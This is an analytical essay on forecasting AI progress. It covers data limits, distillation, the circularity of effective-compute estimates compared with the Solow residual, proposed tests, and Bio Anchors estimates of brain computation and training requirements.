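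Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, training on all the data unfiltered will beat using a standard filter at around $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, and training runs would reach it in about 2030 if their compute kept growing 5x a year. The prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the date is very rough. Filtering should still help at current scales, but probably by less than small experiments suggest. The result also applies only to filtering, so it gives no reason to think that a mathematician's worked proof helps a large model less than it helps a small one.

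### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Some of the largest efficiency gains on record come from distillation. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example. BERT, the teacher, was a Google language model that predicted missing words. For the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", it gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to "future", "story" and "world". In ordinary training, a model would learn only from the word that was actually used. DistilBERT, the student, learned to match the whole set of probabilities, so it learned more from each sentence.

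The student had 40% fewer parameters than BERT and scored 97% as high on a standard set of language tests. According to Epoch AI, training it took about 3% of BERT's compute. On a chart of score against training compute, that looks like a software gain of more than 30x within about a year.

But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. Sanh and colleagues even copied half of BERT's layers into the student as a starting point. Starting from random numbers cost 3.7 points, more than the 2.5 points that separated the finished student from its teacher. Let $T$ be the teacher's training compute, $S$ the student's, and $n$ the number of students that share the teacher. If the student is about as good as the teacher, the gain with the teacher's compute included is

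$$\frac{T}{S + T/n}$$

With $T = 100$ and $S = 3$, a single student gives a gain of 0.97, a small loss. Ten students give a gain of 7.7, and only a very large number of students would bring it close to 33.

Controlled experiments at Apple lead to the same conclusion. For *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained student and teacher models with up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student compute. Given enough data or compute, distillation never reached a lower loss than ordinary training.

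Published estimates of the compute saved by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can be very large when someone else has already trained the teacher model. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), at Lenovo, report that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters was over 2,000 times as compute-efficient as training its ordinary counterpart. The gain also varies a lot by subject. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 93% on a set of maths problems, against the teacher's 97%, but only 49% on PhD-level science questions, against 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

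A company that is catching up can leave the teacher model's compute out of its estimates, because it doesn't have to pay for it. Frontier companies have no better teacher, so a trend that includes distilled models makes forecasts for the frontier too early, as Scher's catch-up rates do. Distilled models are getting harder to exclude, since Hugging Face reports that distillation was widely used in the post-training of frontier models in 2026. Synthetic data raises the same problem whenever a larger model wrote it.

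### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for models usefully training on the same text several times. The paper projected that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still gives that range, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

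The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers use it. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers split compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the stock is enough for a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. But developers often train a smaller model on more text than the optimal amount, because a smaller model costs less to run. With five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and with 100 times it would have run out in 2025. Meta had already trained one Llama 3 model with ten times the optimal number.

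New text won't appear fast enough to keep up with the growth of training sets. In 2024 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that the amount of data on the internet was growing about 7% a year, while training sets were growing 200%.

Under the scaling law for language models, if $D$ stops growing, a developer can still use more compute to add parameters, but the data term $qD^{-\beta}$ stays constant. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that term makes up about 55% of the loss above the floor in an optimal run, so even an infinitely large model could remove only the other 45%. Optimal scaling, which increases data along with parameters, would achieve the same reduction with about 50 times as much compute. Current growth would deliver that 50-fold increase in under two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar limit of about two orders of magnitude. A forecast that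 needs a millionfold increase in effective compute would fail badly if nothing offset this limit.

Earlier warnings were premature, though. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be as good as books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm. Better methods can evidently increase the usable supply, but not indefinitely, because further training on a page adds little after many repetitions.

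### A slowdown without a stop

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, says a shortage of data or energy could plausibly make progress slow or level off by 2030. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that progress would slow, but not that it would level off. It discusses the period after AI has matched human researchers, when AI might improve its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

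Forethought considers the quantity of data the smallest of the problems in that period, because better software reduces the need for data as well as for compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Improving the quality of data is harder, because so far developers have done it mostly by extracting what people already know, from the web or from paid experts. Once AI is better than the experts, it would have to construct better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers it can check.

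The remaining difficulty is that training data covers new methods poorly. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and AI may be worse at working with the new method than with the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

Forethought argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and just under 7 months, each three-quarters as long as the last. If poor data makes each step 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

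This works only if the handicap stays constant. If good data became 40% harder to get at every step, each step would take 5% longer than the one before ($0.75 \times 1.4 = 1.05$), and progress would decelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because humans have produced no data at any level above their own, and every new paradigm starts without a body of existing data. That explains why the problem persists, but it doesn't show that constructing better data gets no harder as AI gets further ahead of humans. Forethought's best evidence is that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the handicap is probably small.

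The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Forethought thinks data could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI learns to do AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but very little data that demonstrates research taste. Many compute-based forecasts predict when that stage will happen, so even on Forethought's view, a shortage of data could mean their dates are too early.

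### Turning compute into data

Epoch AI replies that compute can produce the missing data. In reinforcement learning, people supply the problems and a program to check the answers, and the model uses compute to generate the attempts it learns from. Epoch AI argues that training could therefore keep growing even if human-written data grew much more slowly, and it calls the data problem "surmountable" for training runs that use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2025. Recent progress is consistent with this. Forethought notes that the scarcity of high-quality text should have slowed AI progress in 2025, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the pace.

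If the reply is right, data isn't a fully separate input, because a developer with enough chips can generate some of it. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so if the developer keeps one of every 30 tokens a model writes, generating the data takes about ten times as much compute as training on it. A forecaster who counts only the training compute would attribute to software an improvement that came from chips.

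Training on synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues found that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as maths and coding. A model also has to solve a problem occasionally to produce correct answers it can learn from. Forethought observes that models trained on purely synthetic data often do worse than those also trained on some human text.

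For everything else, developers still need people to write examples or build environments, one kind of work at a time. Millidge takes this as a sign that current models lack the learning ability a general AI would need, and so expects advanced AI somewhat later. A commenter in the forum discussion drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that companies can identify a valuable skill their models lack, build training data for it, and repeat. The commenter thought this process, which AI is already helping to run, might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models never learn as efficiently as people do.

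The two sides disagree about how much it costs to add a skill and how far each skill carries over to others. A laboratory could measure both by recording what it spent to bring a model up to a professional standard in a field such as accounting, then testing the model on related work for which it had bought no data. If larger models needed less new data for each further profession, compute would be replacing data. If the cost of data stayed the same for every profession, forecasters would need a separate estimate of how quickly companies can collect it.

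## Whether effective compute explains capability or restates it

Better data, longer thinking and new training methods all enter a forecast through the software factor, $A$. Forecasters can seldom measure $A$ directly, so they usually calculate it by comparing a model's capability with its training compute. Critics can object that this is circular, because if $A$ is whatever number makes compute match the observed capability, effective compute would fit any outcome and so can't explain the one observed.

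### A software factor for every score

Suppose the reference method scores 40 on some test with $10^{24}$ FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Two developers each train a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, enough for the reference method to score 50. Model X scores 60 and model Y scores 45. The reference method would need $10^{26}$ FLOP to score 60 and about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ to score 45, so $A$ is 10 for X and 0.32 for Y. If a forecaster multiplies each model's training compute by its $A$ and looks up the result on the reference curve, they get the correct scores of 60 and 45.

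The formula has one free number for each model, so it can fit any pair of scores exactly. It would have fit just as well if the two scores had been reversed, or if both models had scored 20. Saying that X did better because it had more effective compute therefore only restates, in different units, that X did better.

The explanation would not be circular if somebody had estimated $A$ before testing the models. If small experiments had shown that X's method was 3.2 times as efficient as the reference method, the predicted score would have been 55, and the actual score of 60 would have shown that the prediction was wrong. The charge of circularity therefore applies to estimating $A$ from the test scores, not to effective compute itself.

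Whitfill and colleagues estimate the rate of software progress after the fact. They start from $Y = F(AC)$, where $Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is training compute, and rearrange it to get

$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\varepsilon} - g_C$$

where each $g$ is a continuous growth rate and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of about 0.45 that they measured within model families. If horizons double every seven months and training compute grows 4x a year, software improves roughly 3.5x a year, which is also their own estimate. If horizons had doubled every five months, the formula would have given about 10x a year. If they had doubled every 14 months, it would have shown software getting about 7% *worse* each year. This is a reasonable way to measure past software progress for anyone who already accepts the product form. But the result can't then serve as evidence that software progress caused the rise in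 horizons, because the rise in horizons is where it came from.

### What economists concluded about the residual

Economists have argued about a similar factor since the 1950s. Robert Solow wrote an economy's output $Q$ as $A \times F(K, L)$, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is productivity. The growth of $A$, the Solow residual, is the growth of output minus the contributions of the two inputs:

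$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{\dot Q}{Q} - s_K\frac{\dot K}{K} - s_L\frac{\dot L}{L}$$

The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001) gives official figures for American private business. Between 1948 and 1973 output grew 4.0% a year. Capital and labour explained 1.9 points of that growth, and the residual made up the other 2.1. Between 1973 and 1996 output grew 2.7% a year, and the residual was only 0.3 points.

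Extending the earlier trend from 1973 would have predicted a 61% rise in productivity by 1996, but the actual rise was about 7%. Griliches (1998) recalls in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that many economists expected the old rate to continue, and their later explanations for the slowdown were not very convincing. The residual could show that productivity growth had slowed, but not why.

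Moses Abramovitz had warned in 1956 that the residual was "a measure of our ignorance". Hulten points out that it contains technical and organisational innovation, which economists want to measure, along with measurement errors, missing variables and the effects of using the wrong equation. Economists kept the residual as a measurement but spent decades trying to replace it with causes they could measure separately. In 1967 Jorgenson and Griliches argued that careful measurement of the inputs should make the residual disappear, and their own estimates nearly eliminated it. Edward Denison replied that much of their result came from the years they had chosen and from an adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines, and that the true residual was still large.

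A later study by Prucha and Nadiri broke down the residual in the American electrical machinery industry, where it grew about 2% a year from 1960 to 1980. They attributed 42% of this growth to economies of scale, 35% to technical innovation and 21% to the costs of adjusting inputs, leaving 2% unexplained. Treating the whole residual as innovation would have overstated innovation almost threefold. The software factor may contain a similar mixture, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain in AI to methods whose advantage grows with scale.

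The residual also depends on how economists measure output. In 1986, American statisticians began adjusting computer prices for quality. Their new index fell by about 15% a year, whereas they had previously assumed that prices stayed constant. According to Griliches, this index accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. An AI forecaster who switches from one set of benchmarks to another can likewise change $A$ even if the software stays the same.

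*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies this accounting to people who used language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56% of the time saved with newer models to training compute and the remaining 44% to algorithmic progress, which it calls effectively the Solow residual of AI production. The 44% includes users' learning, which isn't a property of the model. The figure may also be too low, because compute and software improved over the same years, so a line that relates time saved to compute alone will include some of the effect of better software.

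One criticism from economics applies only partly to effective compute. The money value of output equals wages plus profits by definition, so an equation relating the money values of output, capital and labour can fit well whatever the technology is. Felipe and McCombie (2023) conclude that such equations can't reveal anything about technology, but they accept that the problem doesn't arise when economists count physical units. A FLOP is a physical unit, and nobody calculates test scores from FLOP, so a relation between scores and training compute can be a real discovery. But if a forecaster defines $A$ as capability divided by compute, the same problem arises, because $A$ times compute then equals capability by definition.

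### Effective compute without an independent measurement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets its requirement by extending a curve of time horizons against effective compute. The forecasters placed past models on that curve by simulating the growth of training compute and software, so they used no independent measurement of effective compute. One of the forecasters has said that the team would like to interpret effective compute as abstract "capability".

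Effective compute makes no difference to such a forecast as long as everything keeps growing at its past rate. Suppose horizons double every seven months and an Automated Coder needs 12 more doublings, which would take the horizon from five hours to about ten working years. Extending the horizon trend alone gives a wait of seven years.

Now suppose the forecaster uses effective compute instead, with training compute growing 5x a year and software improving 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, or 8.2 orders of magnitude over seven years, so that is the requirement. If the forecaster had put software progress at 10x a year, the requirement would have been 11.9 orders of magnitude, but the supply would also have grown faster, and the forecast would still be seven years. An error in the software rate cancels because it affects the requirement and the supply equally.

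The error stops cancelling when an input departs from its trend. If training compute growth falls to 2x a year and software keeps its pace, the first version gives 10.6 years and the second 9.1, while the plain extrapolation still gives seven. So effective compute does add a forecast of what happens if compute growth slows. But that forecast is only as accurate as the estimate of software progress, and published estimates vary very widely.

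AI Futures Project defends its model by pointing out that METR's simple extrapolation doesn't account for possible changes in the trend: compute and hiring may slow down, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may become easier than the last. The new model's date for a "superhuman coder" was about five years later than the date from the group's April 2025 model. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from treating experiment compute as an input. The remaining year came from revised parameters, mostly concerning time horizons. The extra structure therefore changes the forecast, but this doesn't show that it makes the forecast more accurate.

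A forecaster can also get some of this benefit without estimating $A$. Whitfill and colleagues forecast with a rule that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of physical compute. They needed an assumption about how $A$ responds to compute to derive this rule, but an observer could test it using only time horizons and physical compute.

### What the product form rules out

Defenders of effective compute can reply that the product form has falsifiable implications. One is that doubling software efficiency is worth exactly as much as doubling training compute, at every scale. If a new method halves the compute needed in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP, it must also halve the compute needed in a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

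This claim predicts the parallel lines that Whitfill and colleagues found for the Llama and Qwen models, and clearly different slopes would have counted against it. But they acknowledge that other theoretical models predict parallel lines too. Suppose Qwen's developers had found better data that tripled the time horizon at every model size. The whole line would move up, which for a straight line looks the same as moving left, so one could describe the improvement equally well as a tripled horizon or as a reduction in the compute needed for a given horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test the claim because it had too few suitable models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute.

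The product form also implies that a single number predicts performance on many tasks. Suppose one developer trains a large model with an old method, another trains a small model with a new method, and the two models do equally well in mathematics. They then have the same effective compute, so they should also do equally well in law, biology and translation. If a model is tested on 38 benchmarks whose curves are already known, one score is enough to determine $A$, and each of the other 37 could test the prediction. But if the forecaster gives a benchmark its own $A$ whenever the prediction misses, the scores can no longer show that the prediction is wrong.

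One number may not be enough. Distilled models can nearly match their teachers in mathematics but fall far behind in science, and the gain from reasoning models varies widely between tasks. One version of the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has two capabilities, a narrow one useful for improving algorithms and a broad one that determines economic output. The narrow one could accelerate without the broad one if, for instance, AI learned to optimise training code faster than developers could collect data on ordinary work. A forecaster who tracked a single capability might then wrongly expect the acceleration to spread to the whole economy.

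Effective compute could still be useful to forecasters if it predicted most scores to within a few points, even with some differences between subjects. An error that grows with the length of the forecast would be more serious, and a wrong assumption about scale could produce one.

### If better software has to wait for compute

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could happen. It compares the product form, in which capability is $A \times T$, with an extreme alternative, $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the level of software and $T$ is training compute. In the alternative, raising $A$ above $T$ adds nothing until training compute increases. Cunningham and colleagues call the product form misspecified because of experiments by Gundlach's group. One clear case of a software gain that grows with scale is indeed enough to refute the product form, which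 assumes that software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale.

The table compares the two forms in arbitrary units. If the alternative were true, a forecaster who divided capability by compute would get the software factor in the last column.

| Software $A$ | Compute $T$ | $A \times T$ | $\min(A,T) \times T$ | Calculated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
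| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The two forms agree in the first two rows, so a forecaster who had seen only those rows couldn't choose between them. In the third row, researchers improve software another tenfold without getting more compute. Under the product form, capability also rises tenfold, but under the alternative it stays where it was.

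In the last row, compute rises tenfold and nobody discovers anything. Capability rises tenfold under the product form. Under the alternative it rises a hundredfold, because the extra compute also makes the earlier discoveries usable. The forecaster would report a tenfold improvement in software for a period with no new software. A model of AI research fitted to that figure would exaggerate what researchers, human or AI, could achieve without more chips.

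The appendix also explains why the alternative may be too pessimistic. Most of the important methods may work best at large scale *because* developers have been getting more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, researchers might turn to such methods, as those in universities already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Some evidence suggests that research can help small runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. That figure concerns loss on text, so it doesn't show that small runs have gained as much in other abilities.

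A single $A$ can also hide a limit inside the software itself. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each of which takes half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of what it was, so $A$ rises 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no compute, $A$ would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt. A forecaster who tracked only $A$, without measuring the two processes separately, might expect the rise to continue when it was nearly over.

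### Tests that effective compute could fail

An informative test would compare effective compute with results that nobody used to calculate it:

1. **New models.** Before anyone tests a model, the forecaster records its training compute and an estimate of $A$ from small experiments, and publishes a predicted score. Effective compute has to do better than training compute alone, and better than extending past scores by date.
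2. **Larger runs.** Researchers measure the gain from a new method at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP, then predict the gain at $10^{22}$. The product form predicts no change.
3. **Different routes to the same total.** A laboratory trains a large model with an old method and a small one with a new method, choosing the sizes so that the two match in mathematics. It then compares them on tasks that played no part in the estimate of $A$.
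4. **A change in the growth of compute.** When a developer's compute starts to grow more slowly, the forecaster checks whether its models' capabilities also grow more slowly, and by the predicted amount. On OpenAI's own spending projections, the first such chance would come after about 2028.

A good fit to past models wouldn't be evidence that effective compute explains capability if the forecaster had chosen $A$ to produce that fit. A correctly predicted date would also be weak evidence if compute and software had both stayed on trend, because extending the capability trend would have given the same date.

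The prediction also has to be precise enough that results could prove it wrong. Each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a forecaster allows software progress to be anywhere from 2x to 50x a year, the one-year predictions span about 21 points. The top score has recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so that range could include both almost no software progress and a dramatic acceleration.

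Forecasters would also have to agree beforehand on how to calculate $A$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. If one judge calculated $A$ from mathematics tests and another from office work, they could examine the same models in 2029 and disagree about who had been right.

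Laboratories could run the first three tests now with their own records. Outsiders could run the second and third at modest scale with open-weight models. To run the first, they would need training compute figures that the developers of most closed models no longer publish.

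## Whether brain computation can be compared with training compute

A laboratory could run all of those tests and still not know how much effective compute an advanced AI needs. Bio Anchors (Cotra 2020), whose full title is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, bases its estimate of this requirement on the brain. It starts with an estimate of how fast a brain computes and converts that speed into the total compute needed to train a comparable AI. Critics object to both the speed estimate and the conversion.

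### How fast a brain computes

The speed comes mainly from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), in which Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks could do what the steel does, but you wouldn't know whether fewer would be enough.

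Carlsmith tried four methods and set out the arithmetic in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The method he trusts most counts spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send each other through connections called synapses. A brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That means $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes arrive at synapses every second. If each arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain needs $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. The same range allows up to a million FLOP per second for computing whether each neuron fires, and plausibly covers learning too. Brain cells also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse between them, but most of these are slower or less precise, so Carlsmith doubts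 that they add much.

The second method starts with the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of $10^9$ calculations per second, assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and deep networks that predict its output use roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. The whole brain is $10^3$ to $10^6$ times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

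One can do the same with the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP per second to classify ten images a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that the visual cortex uses 1% of its capacity for this task and that matching people fully would take 100 times the network's compute. Carlsmith calls both assumed numbers "very made-up".

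The third method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's power, about 20 watts, could perform at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second if each FLOP erased one bit, and fewer if each erased several. The brain may not work by anything like FLOP, so this isn't a strict ceiling.

The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano judged the brain no better at this than one V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. The research group AI Impacts made a similar comparison with supercomputers and got a much higher figure. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

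| Method | Range (FLOP per second) | Central figure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | about $10^{15}$ |
| Retina, Moravec's estimate | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ | none |
| Retina, deep networks | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ | none |
| Visual cortex | $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ |
| Energy limit | up to $7 \times 10^{21}$ | none |
| Communication, Christiano | $10^{14}$ or less | none |
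| Communication, AI Impacts | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ | none |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. One H100 performs about $10^{15}$, so a 30,000-dollar chip may already compute as fast as a brain. Carlsmith warns that having enough compute doesn't mean human-level AI is close, since somebody still has to create the software, and training it takes far more compute than running it.

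### From a speed to a training total

The simplest way to get a total is to treat growing up as a training run. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and a person takes about $10^9$ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is the lifetime anchor, which Cotra somewhat arbitrarily multiplied by 1,000, for a median of $10^{27}$ FLOP. She raised it because models already needed much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physics. Christiano had also found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was a bit like manufacturing a mind.

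The three neural network anchors ask what it would take to train a brain-sized model by current methods. Cotra assumed that the model would run at $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's speed, and have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training total is then

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{0.8}$$

where $F$ is the model's speed, $P$ is its number of parameters and $K$ is a constant of about 1,700, which Cotra estimated from existing models. $KP^{0.8}$ is the number of separate trials the model needs to learn from. $H$ is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

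Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. It might have 3 billion parameters, run at $10^{11}$ FLOP per second and need a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives a training requirement of about 65 billion trials and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Training GPT-4 later took about that much compute, but OpenAI didn't train it for this task, so the estimate remains untested.

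The horizon can be as short as a second for predicting the next word. It could be months or years for learning a new profession, because the developer has to wait that long to see how well the model has learned. Evolution worked at that pace, since natural selection favoured one brain over another only after the animal had lived and reproduced.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in human DNA, about 750 million. Evolution searched among small genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed the average ancestor was something like a tiny worm performing $10^4$ FLOP per second, with $10^{21}$ of them alive at any time, for about $10^{16}$ seconds. Multiplying these gives $10^{41}$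 FLOP.

| Anchor | Horizon | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not used | $10^{27}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | not used | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

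The other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra also lowered the probability of totals that companies could already afford in 2020, since somebody would probably have noticed if they were enough. This raised the lifetime median to $10^{28}$.

The horizon affects the total more than the brain estimate does. The median rises ten-million-fold from the short-horizon to the long-horizon neural network anchor, though both use the same brain estimate. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and illustrated how hard it is to estimate. Suppose some fraction of the training is on one-second skills, the same fraction of the rest is on ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows what the fraction would be, or whether skills divide up like this.

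### Neurons don't perform FLOP

A FLOP is an exact operation, whereas a neuron receives thousands of noisy signals along branching fibres. The number of FLOP needed to match a neuron depends on how much of this a computer has to imitate. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues fitted a deep network to the behaviour of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith notes that a model that needs this much computation could imply $10^{21}$ FLOP per second for the whole brain, or $10^{10}$ per neuron, compared with at most $10^6$ per neuron in the main estimate. This would raise the lifetime anchor from $10^{24}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP before any adjustment.

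This result shows that a large network is one way to imitate a neuron, but not that the brain's abilities depend on everything the network imitates. The resources needed for imitation are also a poor measure of computing power when neurons imitate a computer. Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors, because synapses are noisy. Judging a pocket calculator by the number of synapses needed to imitate it would therefore greatly overstate its power.

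The level of detail matters even more than the choice of network. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take from $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, for a model of groups of neurons, to $10^{43}$, for one that tracks individual molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail would take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$, well above Carlsmith's central figure. However, people who attend such a workshop aren't a random sample of experts.

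Neuroscientists can't yet say which level is enough. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. More data alone may not help. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate at will, and still couldn't work out how it processed information.

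Researchers could use a working simulation of the worm to test spike counting as a way of estimating a brain's computation. They could simplify the simulation step by step until its behaviour went wrong, then count the FLOP per second used by the last version that worked. If the answer was near Cotra's $10^4$, spike counting would look sound. If it was $10^{10}$, the estimates for the human brain would probably have to rise a lot.

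Carlsmith accepts much of this objection. He considers "the FLOP equivalent of the brain" ambiguous and claims only that certain compute budgets are probably big enough. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. That is a big assumption, since the brain modeller Eugene Izhikevich lacked the memory to store his simulation's connections and had to regenerate them at every step.

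### Childhood and evolution as training runs

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's speed would cover only the compute needed to run a mind, not to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses $10^{10}$ FLOP per image but took $10^{19}$ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. That ratio can't be worked out from the compute per image. For a brain-sized AI, the ratio also has to be estimated some other way, and the anchors give very different values. The lifetime anchor starts from 32 years of running, while the short-horizon anchor, at $10^{31}$ FLOP for a model that runs at $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, implies about 30 million years.

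It's also unclear which part of human history corresponds to training. A newborn's brain has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model usually starts from random numbers. Leaving evolution out therefore understates the compute a developer would need. Including it adds an enormous amount of computation that may have contributed very little, since the number of worms alive depended on how many the environment could feed, and animals often survived by luck. But the $10^{41}$ figure covers only nervous systems, and a developer who wanted to rerun evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

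Cotra compares evolution's computation with the roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. All the nervous systems on the planet would have performed that much in less than a second of evolutionary time, so on the evolution anchor AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra takes this as evidence that the anchor is too high, but a critic can fairly conclude that we learn little about AI by counting evolution's FLOP.

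The genome anchor has a different weakness in that nobody knows how to make 750 million parameters expand into a brain-sized network. Cotra argues that if researchers knew how, they could have trained the video-game learner for two or three million dollars, and as of 2020 nobody had. Cotra found the anchor more plausible as a guess at the unknown fraction of a model's training that would need a long horizon.

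### Equal watts and equal operations

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objects more broadly that matching a chip's FLOP to the brain's doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive, because computers and brains use operations so differently. He compares this to matching their power use. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains also use power very differently.

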